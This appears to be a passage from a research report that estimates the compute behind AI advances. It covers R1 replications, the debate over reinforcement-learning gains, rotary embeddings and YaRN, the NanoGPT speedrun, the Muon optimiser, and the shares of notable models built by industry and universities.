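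The best public evidence on the cost of failed trials comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that final runs took only 7 to 9% of the GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, and development took the rest. If the same ratio held at DeepSeek, the reinforcement learning behind R1 would have cost $3.3 million to $4.2 million, including development. This estimate is rough, since R1-Zero was itself partly an experiment and DeepSeek may have needed fewer trials. Still, it suggests that $294,000 is closer to the cost of repeating R1's training, with V3-Base and the right settings already in hand, than to the cost of inventing it.

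### The replications

Days after R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley posted TinyZero. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 44 + 19 + 35 = 98. The model learned to try combinations, check them and start again. Training it cost less than $30. A version with 0.5 billion parameters learned only to guess. TinyZero reproduced the change in behaviour on a narrow puzzle, which is little evidence about mathematics in general.

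In SimpleRL-Zoo, Weihao Zeng and colleagues, mainly at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, trained ten base models on about 8,000 maths problems. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, or a little over a day on eight. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Llama 3.1 8B improved greatly on GSM8K but reached only 23.0% on MATH-500.

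Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere trained their model s1 without reinforcement learning. They collected solutions from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 of them, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Choosing those 1,000 examples from an initial 59,000 took more work than the final run. They also lengthened the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

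DeepScaleR, also from Berkeley, applied reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The team first limited solutions to 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 16,000 and 24,000, because long solutions take most of the compute. The run took 3,800 A100-hours, and the team estimated that it would have taken about 70,000 without this schedule.

DAPO, by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is the most direct test of DeepSeek's recipe. Plain GRPO reached 30% on the AIME with Qwen2.5-32B, while DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. The team raised its score to 50% with several changes. For example, it allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens and replaced problems the model solved on every attempt or on none. The published R1 recipe evidently left out details that mattered. A run in the DAPO project's software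 used 128 H800s.

In November 2025, the Chinese social media company Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, which it trained using both copied solutions and reinforcement learning. Weibo put the cost of post-training at $7,800. The model narrowly beat R1 on the AIME. But it scored only about 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1, evidently because much of R1's knowledge doesn't fit into 1.5 billion parameters.

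| Project | Starting model | Training | Hardware or cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Reinforcement learning | Under $30 | Learns Countdown |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B and nine others | Reinforcement learning | 16 GPUs for 15 hours | MATH-500: 64.6% to 78.2% |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Copying Gemini | 16 H100s for 26 minutes | AIME: 26.7% to 56.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5-billion-parameter copy of R1 | Reinforcement learning after copying | 3,800 A100-hours, about $4,500 | AIME: 28.8% to 43.1% |
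| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 128 H800s | AIME: near 0% to 50% |
| VibeThinker | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Copying, then reinforcement learning | $7,800 | AIME: 6.7% to 80.3% |

The AIME results are all on the two 2024 exams, which had 30 questions in total. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little unless a team averages many attempts.

By 2026, small companies were using the same approach on much larger models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes further pre-training on code followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

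### What the small groups inherited

Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, training the 3-billion-parameter model behind TinyZero took about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or more than three years on the eight-H100 server. Training the 32-billion-parameter model behind s1 and DAPO took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 35 years on the same server, which is about 350,000 times the compute used for s1's fine-tuning.

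The quality of a base model matters as well as its size. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues at Stanford trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown in the same way. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked more often than Llama. Llama caught up when the researchers gave it examples of these behaviors before the training, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

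DeepSeek's results also fit this explanation. Its early 7-billion-parameter experiments failed, but the same kind of training raised Qwen2-Math-7B to 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Alibaba had released this base model before o1 existed, so the model's reasoning can't have come from o1's outputs. A group with a good mathematical base model could therefore have made real progress at this size in 2024, though DeepSeek's run took about 10,000 update steps.

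*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tests the same relationship in tiny models. In a family of 20-million-parameter models, those pre-trained on more tokens eventually reached higher performance with reinforcement learning. Cursor also found that lowering Composer 2's pre-training error improved its later results. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works very poorly below some scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward it, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

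Groups that fine-tuned on another model's solutions relied even more on earlier work. DeepSeek compared this method with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 512 solutions per step, brought the model to 47.0% on the AIME, while fine-tuning on R1's 800,000 examples brought it to 72.6%. The fine-tuning run was far smaller, but it could only be done after R1 had been trained.

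Copying can work better on a small budget even without such a strong teacher. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds in a simplified model that fine-tuning on worked solutions is better at small budgets, because reinforcement learning makes little progress until successes become common. At larger budgets, reinforcement learning overtakes fine-tuning because it is no longer limited by errors in the worked solutions. Combining pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning worked best wherever compute was the limit.

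The replications show that post-training a capable open model takes little compute once somebody has published a method. They are weaker evidence that the small groups behind them could have found the method themselves. Those groups knew from o1 that long reasoning improved results, and from R1 that a simple checker was enough to train it. They could skip the experiments with process supervision and search that had failed at DeepSeek.

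### Whether the training adds new ability

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches a model to do much that it couldn't do already. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues at the University of Washington and elsewhere trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with deliberately bad rewards and measured the change in its MATH-500 score.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
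| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Right format only | 13.8 |

The researchers think random rewards, which can't teach mathematics, improved Qwen2.5-Math's results because GRPO's clipping favours whatever the model already does often. The model often reasons by writing computer code, even when it can't run the code, and it is more accurate when it does so. Training with either real or spurious rewards raised the share of its solutions containing code from 65% to over 90%. The same spurious rewards mostly failed to help Llama and Olmo models, which lack this habit.

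Critics gave two further reasons for the large gains. Nikhil Chandak and colleagues pointed out that several of these papers had reported lower starting scores than the same models reach with suitable prompts and settings, so some of the improvement came from learning the test's format. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest more than half the time, so it had probably seen the test during pre-training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped.

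These results cast doubt on replications that tested only Qwen models on old maths problems. They cast much less doubt on R1, which did well on competitions held after its training. For example, it solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better at k = 1, but their base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

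An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average at k = 1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average at k = 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The training makes the model far more reliable on problem A, but the model stops trying the unusual approach that sometimes solves problem B. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while copying a stronger model can add new ones. Shao and colleagues had seen signs of this in *DeepSeekMath*, where reinforcement learning improved the majority vote over many solutions but not pass@k.

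One reply is that pass@k overstates the base model's reasoning ability. In 256 attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer, the model may get the right number through faulty reasoning. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted only solutions with sound reasoning, as judged by another model, and found that the trained models kept their lead at large k.

Others argued that the Tsinghua team had studied runs that were too short. Nvidia's ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved problems the base model never solved in any number of attempts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also says that more reinforcement learning can enable models to do tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of thinking time. However, ProRL's starting model had already learned from R1's outputs, and the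 ProRL run would have taken eight GPUs about 83 days.

Reinforcement learning has practical value even if Yue and colleagues are right that most of a reasoning model's potential comes from pre-training. A base model that finds the right proof once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can recognise that proof. DeepSeek raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4% by taking a majority vote over 64 answers, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer. But if Yue and colleagues are right, a small lab could bring out a model's potential only where somebody had already paid for pre-training.

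### How much compute the gain is worth

Epoch AI estimated the gain by fitting a curve to older models' benchmark scores and pre-training compute, then using it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much. Estimates across several benchmarks and pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute already used.

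Part of the gain comes from longer answers, which take compute every time somebody uses the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Epoch AI compared both modes with the previous Claude and attributed roughly half the gain to training and half to thinking time. Because the gains multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean about threefold from each.

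This estimate depends on guesses about which base models the companies used, and the test questions may have leaked into training data. It also gives more weight to tasks with checkable answers, where reasoning models do best. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

### How the training scales

A small group that invents a better training method can easily misjudge it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study led from Meta. At Epoch AI's utilisation rates, that is roughly 2 to 7 × 10²³ FLOP, comparable with the largest entry in Barnett's catalogue. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve as training compute C grows:

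R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two methods both have R₀ = 0.2 and B = 2. Method 1 has a ceiling of 0.5 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, while method 2 has a ceiling of 0.6 but reaches half its gain only after 3,000.

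| GPU-hours | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 4,000 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 16,000 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

A lab with eight GPUs would take five days to reach the first row and nearly three months to reach the last. If it stopped at the first row, it would choose the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in practice: large batches and longer answers looked worse early on but eventually did better. Computing the network's last layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling of one setup from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other popular changes affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

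ScaleRL combines techniques that others had published, including a training objective from MiniMax. Its developers used their large budget mainly to find out which existing ideas continued to help at larger scale. Fitting a curve to early results also reduces the need for long runs. In the largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the result at 100,000. But the fits were reliable only if they left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about eight days on eight GB200s, and the tests extrapolated to only two to three times the compute used for the fit.

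Reinforcement learning takes so much compute partly because each solution yields very little information. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote over 10,000 tokens per solution on average, and the checker returned only a yes or no for each solution, whereas pre-training provides a training signal at every token. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the chips that updated the parameters were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for other chips to finish writing solutions. The final post-training of that model took 97,000 H100-hours, or 16 months on eight chips. The 7-billion-parameter version took 10,000 H100-hours, or 52 days on the same number of chips.

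Tuning takes still more compute. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the theory of reinforcement learning is less developed than that of pre-training, so the team had to find good settings by running many experiments. Even for the simpler fine-tuning stage, it tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, which would take eight GPUs more than six months.

Developers have also increased this stage's share of compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.75% as many GPU-hours as its base model's pre-training. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1. Reinforcement learning made up 17% of all GPU-hours for Olmo 3, counting development but not synthetic data generation. In February 2026, Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that the model's post-training had used more compute than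 its base model's pre-training.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes this as a change from the years up to 2023, when developers made progress mostly by scaling up pre-training. Epoch AI responds to such criticism by saying that little public data exists on how reinforcement learning scales, and that its efficiency has probably improved a good deal since o1.

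A small lab often can't run this training on the largest open models. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3.2 needed 512 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, and that each step took 50 minutes, or 427 chip-hours. The researchers removed most of the model's experts so they could study failed runs with less compute. The reduced model took 13 chip-hours per step but still needed 64 chips.

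## Contributions from open-source communities and startups

Hobbyists, volunteers and small companies can't train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3.2, but it uses several of their ideas. One is rotary position embedding, now the standard way to encode each token's position in a Transformer. Jianlin Su first described it in blog posts in early 2021, while working at Zhuiyi, a Chinese startup that made customer-service software. His five coauthors on the later paper worked there too, according to Modular's *Rotary Position Embedding (RoPE)* (2024).

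### Position as rotation

The original Transformer adds position markers to each token's numbers. Su's method rotates the queries and keys instead. It splits a query into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position m, it turns the point through the angle mθ:

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁ cos mθ − x₂ sin mθ, x₁ sin mθ + x₂ cos mθ)

It does the same to the keys. The score for a query at position m and a key at position n then depends only on their contents and the distance m − n. Suppose the query and key are both (1, 0) and θ is 30°.

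| Query position | Key position | Rotated query | Rotated key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | (−0.87, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| 12 | 10 | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 |
| 12 | 9 | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 |

Each pair of numbers turns by its own angle per token. With the original settings and 128 numbers per key, the fastest pair turns about 57° per token, and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a full circle. The fast pairs help the model distinguish neighbouring words, and the slow ones provide a rough measure of longer distances.

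*The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024) reports that Su's model, in its first tests, beat the original Transformer at translation and learned faster than BERT, but clearly outperformed the fully trained BERT on only three of six datasets. Barnett estimates that the experiments used 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about eight and a half hours.

EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that started on the chat platform Discord, then explained the method in English and ran its own comparison. Its *Rotary Embeddings* gives the perplexity of models that differ only in how they encode position.

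| Position method | About 125 million parameters | About 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned markers, as in GPT-3 | 16.59 | 9.39 |
| Learned distances, as in Google's T5 | 16.46 | 9.23 |
| Rotary | 15.78 | 8.78 |

The larger rotary model learned about 30% faster than the one with learned markers, and rotation added only 1 to 3% to the running time. By the 6ND formula, all six models took about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one day on the eight-H100 server. EleutherAI used rotary embeddings in its GPT-J and GPT-NeoX models, as did Google in PaLM and Meta in LLaMA. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls the method a core component of Transformers for language, images and 3D data, and rewrites it as a matrix multiplication to make it run faster on Huawei's chips.

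### Longer texts from a Reddit post

A rotary model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens does badly on longer ones, because its slowly rotating pairs of dimensions reach angles that didn't occur in training. In 2023, a hobbyist known as kaiokendev and a team at Meta independently found a simple remedy called position interpolation. To extend the limit by a factor of s, it divides every position by s, which keeps longer texts within the range used in training. But this also shrinks the angle between neighbouring tokens. EleutherAI explains that the model normally needs fine-tuning on 1 to 10 billion tokens to adapt, and becomes slightly worse on short texts.

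That June, Bowen Peng posted a better idea on Reddit, in a forum for people who run language models at home. The angle of pair d is θ_d = b^(−2d/D), where D is the number of entries in a key and b is 10,000. Peng left the positions alone and raised b:

b′ = b × s^(D/(D − 2))

For D = 128 and s = 4, b′ is about 40,900. The fastest pair turns as before, the slowest turns at a quarter of its original speed, and the others fall in between. Peng called the method "NTK-aware" after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn fine detail. The method let existing models read longer texts without further training, although position interpolation still did better after fine-tuning.

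Three months later, researchers at Meta published a study on handling long texts in which they also raised b. Barnett lists this change as one of Llama 3's innovations. By that estimate, Meta's experiments used 10²² FLOP, or 37 days on the eight-H100 server. Meta learned more about how well the change worked because it trained its models at length, but a hobbyist had already proposed it using almost no compute.

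A GitHub user then contributed a method that fixed the weakness after fine-tuning. It leaves unchanged any pair that makes more than 32 full turns within the original text length, applies full interpolation to pairs that make less than one, and blends the two for the rest. Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research, an open-source AI startup, worked with Honglu Fan of EleutherAI and Enrico Shippole to combine this method with a small correction to the attention scores, and they published the result as YaRN. The correction multiplies both queries and keys by 0.1 ln(s) + 1, or about 1.28 when s = 16.

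Peng and colleagues used their YaRN method to extend the context window of Meta's Llama 2 from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens in 400 training steps, on about 1.7 billion tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this took about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or roughly twice that with attention included. A server with eight H100s could do this training in about 14 hours. DeepSeek later used YaRN to extend V3's context window, and OpenAI used it in its open gpt-oss models.

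The same community needed models that fit on home computers. In March 2023, days after Meta released LLaMA, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which runs such models on ordinary processors. Like GPTQ, it doesn't reduce the compute needed for training. One of its common formats stores parameters in groups of 32, with 4 bits for each parameter and a shared 16-bit scale, or 4.5 bits per parameter on average. This format shrinks LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter version from 13.5 to 3.8 gigabytes and raises its perplexity from 5.91 to 6.16. Because a computer must read every parameter to generate each token, a laptop that reads 100 gigabytes per second can produce at most about 7 tokens a second with the original file and 26 with the smaller one.

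### The NanoGPT speedrun

All these projects adapted an existing design or a finished model. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest organised by Keller Jordan, comes closer to testing how fast people can improve pre-training itself with a small, fixed amount of hardware. Contestants use eight H100s to train a network, as quickly as possible, until its average error on a fixed sample of web text is 3.28 or less (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). They may change the architecture, the optimiser and the code, but not the stream of training text. They must also repeat the run enough times to make luck an unlikely explanation (p < 0.01).

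The starting point, in May 2024, was a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had trained this reproduction in 45 minutes on 10 billion tokens, using about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is less than was used for all but one of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue whose total compute can be measured. By January 2025, the contestants needed three minutes and 0.73 billion tokens. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the training in one such run costs about a dollar.

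The record then hardly moved for six months, and some observers thought there were no improvements left to find. But it fell another 20% over the next three months, mostly through ideas that nobody had published elsewhere, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The table lists some of the largest and most original steps in order. The first four rows come from Jordan's list of records, and the last three from the history in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

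| Change | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better learning rate, rotary embeddings | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.43 |
| Muon, a new optimiser | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26 |
| New activation function, normalised queries and keys | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.47 |
| FlexAttention, a tool for fast attention over selected tokens | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 1.43 |
| Extra parameters for pairs of adjacent tokens | 104.9 s | 99.3 s | 1.06 |
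| Table of short phrases, 8-bit arithmetic and other changes | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 1.69 |
| Hints from a much larger table of phrases | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 5.95 |

Herman Brunborg took the last step in October 2026. While the GPUs train the network, the server's CPUs build a table of which tokens usually follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and other works that appear only a few times in that text, the hints cut the error from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, but most of the overall gain comes from ordinary phrases. A large model trained on trillions of tokens might benefit much less, because its training data already includes many of these phrases. The table also draws on about fifty times as much text as the three-minute runs used, which makes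 the 6.7-second time hard to compare with earlier records.

The nonprofit METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, classified the first 77 speedrun records by where their ideas came from. Thirty-six contributors had made training 31 times faster by March 2026. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, substantially adapted ideas for 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, but a third of the later ones were. The contest shows that people with eight GPUs can apply other groups' discoveries very quickly, but much of its early progress would have been impossible without those discoveries.

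Some of the gains carried over to larger models. Jordan scaled the October 2024 code up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a language test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's later estimate that matching GPT-2 now costs about $73, down from $43,000 in 2019, partly thanks to the speedrun. Cheaper hardware also contributed to that drop. METR cites two analyses that estimate the improvement in FLOP alone at 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, well below the threefold rate that Barnett uses for the whole field.

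### Muon, from the speedrun to Kimi K2

Jordan introduced Muon in October 2024. Like Adam, it decides how to change a network's parameters at each step, but it treats a matrix of parameters as a whole instead of handling each number separately. In slightly simplified form, with G as the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest), the rule for a matrix W is

M ← μM + G

W ← W − η × orth(M)

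M is a running sum of gradients, μ sets how quickly old ones fade, and η is the learning rate. Any matrix is a combination of separate directions, each with a strength. A few strong directions usually dominate the gradient, so the network learns slowly in the others. The function orth keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal.

Computing this exactly would take too long. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse of MIT suggested an old shortcut, the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. Muon scales M so that no strength exceeds 1, calls the result X, and repeats five times:

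X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

This turns a strength of 0.9 into 0.68 and a strength of 0.1 into 0.71, which is close enough to equal. Jordan and colleagues had worked out many of the details in an earlier speed contest on small images, where training took seconds. In *Muon*, Jordan recommends the method only for the matrices inside the network, and AdamW for the remaining parameters.

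By Jordan's measurements, Muon learns as much as Adam from about two thirds of the data, adds less than 2% to the running time and uses less memory. In early 2025, researchers at the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, including Su, who had joined by then, tested it on larger models. They added weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and adjusted the step size to each matrix's shape. They reported that Muon needed 52% of AdamW's FLOP. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Training it with Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have taken 30 years on the server.

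At that scale, Muon made some attention scores grow so large that they could make training unstable, a problem that had not appeared in small runs. Moonshot's solution was to shrink the query and key matrices whenever a score exceeded 100. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, used Muon for GLM-4.5, and DeepSeek adopted it for V4 in 2026.

Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford found smaller gains in 2025, when they compared Muon and nine other optimisers with AdamW, tuning each one carefully. The best optimisers of Muon's type were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Wen's group argued that many studies had compared a well-tuned new optimiser with a poorly tuned AdamW. Correcting the learning rate alone made one standard AdamW recipe up to twice as fast.

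Jordan shares this distrust of papers on optimisers. The speedrun contributor varunneal quotes him as writing, "I only trust speedruns". Competitors in a speedrun have good reason to tune the old method if that would win. But they tune it for a small model, and Wen's results suggest that a gain measured on a small model can shrink as models grow. Moonshot's estimate came from models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, so scale can't explain its disagreement with Stanford. It is still uncertain whether Muon saves half the compute or a tenth, though the big developers evidently find it worth using.

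### How small DeepSeek was

DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 10,000 A100s by 2022, though people often describe DeepSeek as a small company that succeeded with few chips. Together, the A100s could do 3.1 million TFLOP/s, nearly 400 times as much as eight H100s.

DeepSeek's later chip holdings are disputed. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The estimate included roughly 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, a version for China with slower links between chips. The rest were mostly H20s, which do 15% as many operations per second as H100s, so the total would match the computing speed of about 24,000 H100s. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate, and Nvidia said later that year that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

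DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) compares the 2.79 million GPU-hours of V3's final run with the 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and credits multi-head latent attention, mixture-of-experts and low-precision arithmetic for the difference. Mixture-of-experts can account for nearly all of it, because Llama uses eleven times as many parameters per token as V3 (405 billion against 37 billion) and the two models were trained on similar amounts of text.

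At $2 per GPU-hour, V3's final run cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek's report on V3 says this figure omits earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. If V3's final run used the same share of research and development compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (10 to 23%), all of that compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. That would be a small fraction of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, but far more than a lab with one server could afford.

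### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with V2 in May 2024 to reduce the memory a model needs when generating text. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token in each of its parallel calculations, called heads. With V2's 128 heads and 128 entries per key and value, ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

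Multi-head latent attention compresses each token's numbers h into a short list c of 512 numbers, and calculates the keys and values for each head from that:

c = W_c h, k = W_k c, v = W_v c

The model stores only c. Because q · (W_k c) equals (W_kᵀ q) · c, it can apply W_kᵀ to the new query once instead of using W_k to rebuild the key for every old token.

Rotary embeddings prevent this shortcut because they put a rotation between the query and W_k that varies with the distance between tokens, so the model can no longer combine the matrices in advance. DeepSeek therefore added a separate key of 64 numbers, shared by all heads, to encode position.

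This brings the total to 576 numbers per token and layer, 57 times fewer than before. Across V2's 60 layers, in 16-bit format, a text of 100,000 tokens takes 6.9 gigabytes instead of 393. Many models at the time used grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values. With eight groups, it would store 2,048 numbers per token and layer, more than three times as many as DeepSeek's method.

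The memory saving can be calculated, but DeepSeek had to train models to find out whether compression made them worse. It compared ordinary and latent attention at two sizes, about 16 billion and 250 billion total parameters, and latent attention did better on most tests at both. By the 6ND formula, training these four models took 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, the same figure Barnett gives for the innovation. High-Flyer's A100s could have done that in about a day and a half at 40% utilisation. A server with eight H100s would need nearly five months for the two smaller models alone, so a lab with only one server would have had to rely on much shorter runs. Those could have shown that compression did no obvious harm, but not how it affected a model with 250 billion parameters.

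### Startups by hardware

Startups vary enormously in how much hardware they have. The table lists the chips each group used for one project, except for High-Flyer, where it lists total holdings, and Mistral, where it lists the chips planned for a data centre.

| Group | Chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A speedrun contestant | 8 H100s | 8 |
| Nous Research, Hermes 4 (2025) | 192 B200s | About 440 |
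| Prime Intellect, INTELLECT-3 (2025) | 512 H200s | About 510 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | About 2,050 |
| High-Flyer, total (2022) | 10,000 A100s | About 3,150 |
| Mistral, planned (2025) | 18,000 GB300s | About 40,000 |

A startup's age and number of employees are poor guides to its compute. Nous Research and Prime Intellect started from models that other companies had pre-trained, but even 500 H100s is about sixty times what a lab with one server would have. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, pre-trains its own models. Some of the newest research startups plan to have even more compute. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2025, agreed with Nvidia in March 2026 to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation chips, which is enough power for hundreds of thousands of them.

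### The failures nobody counted

Rotary embeddings, NTK-aware scaling and Muon became known because they worked. Nobody knows how many other blog posts, forum threads and weekend experiments led nowhere, so these successes can't show how often small projects succeed, or how much compute each success takes once the failures are counted. Even published ideas often disappoint. EleutherAI remarked in 2021 that very few of the many proposed improvements to the Transformer worked well across different codebases and tasks.

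METR points out the same problem in the speedrun, whose history lists only the attempts that broke a record. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives one of the few counts that include failures. Two AI agents spent two weeks trying to minimise training steps in a version of the contest that let them change little besides the optimiser and its settings. They made about 10,000 runs, which took 14,000 H200-hours, the equivalent of 73 days on eight chips. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

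Human contestants may need far fewer attempts, since they can think longer before each one. They have also stayed ahead since then. The best of the 18 models compared later in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and a newer human record. But if a typical record took even a hundred unsuccessful runs, the contestants together used a hundred times the compute that the record history shows. They could spread those runs over dozens of people and many months, so no contestant needed more than one rented server.

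## Industry and university shares of research, models and compute

Single cases such as Muon and rotary embeddings can't show how much of the field's work comes from universities and how much from companies, so researchers count models, papers and citations. Companies build nearly all the models that experts consider notable, but universities write most of the papers. Papers that report using the most hardware have a share of citations only somewhat larger than their share of papers.

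### Notable models

Companies made 11% of the biggest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published these figures in *Science* in 2023 and summarised them in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*. They took the ten biggest models of each year and averaged over three years, so 96% means about 29 models in 30. They measured size by number of parameters, as Eastwood explains in *Study*, an article from MIT's business school. Parameter counts exaggerate the size of mixture-of-experts models.

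*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compares industry and universities by training compute. It draws on a database of about 650 notable models and selects those in the top quarter for compute among models of the same period. University labs made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. ProtT5-XXL, the largest model that an academic team had trained on unlabelled data, used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but took less than 1% of the compute of the largest company model.

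Universities' share has since fallen to almost zero. In 2025, companies released 87 notable models and universities released one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Another five were joint projects, and two came from other organisations. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

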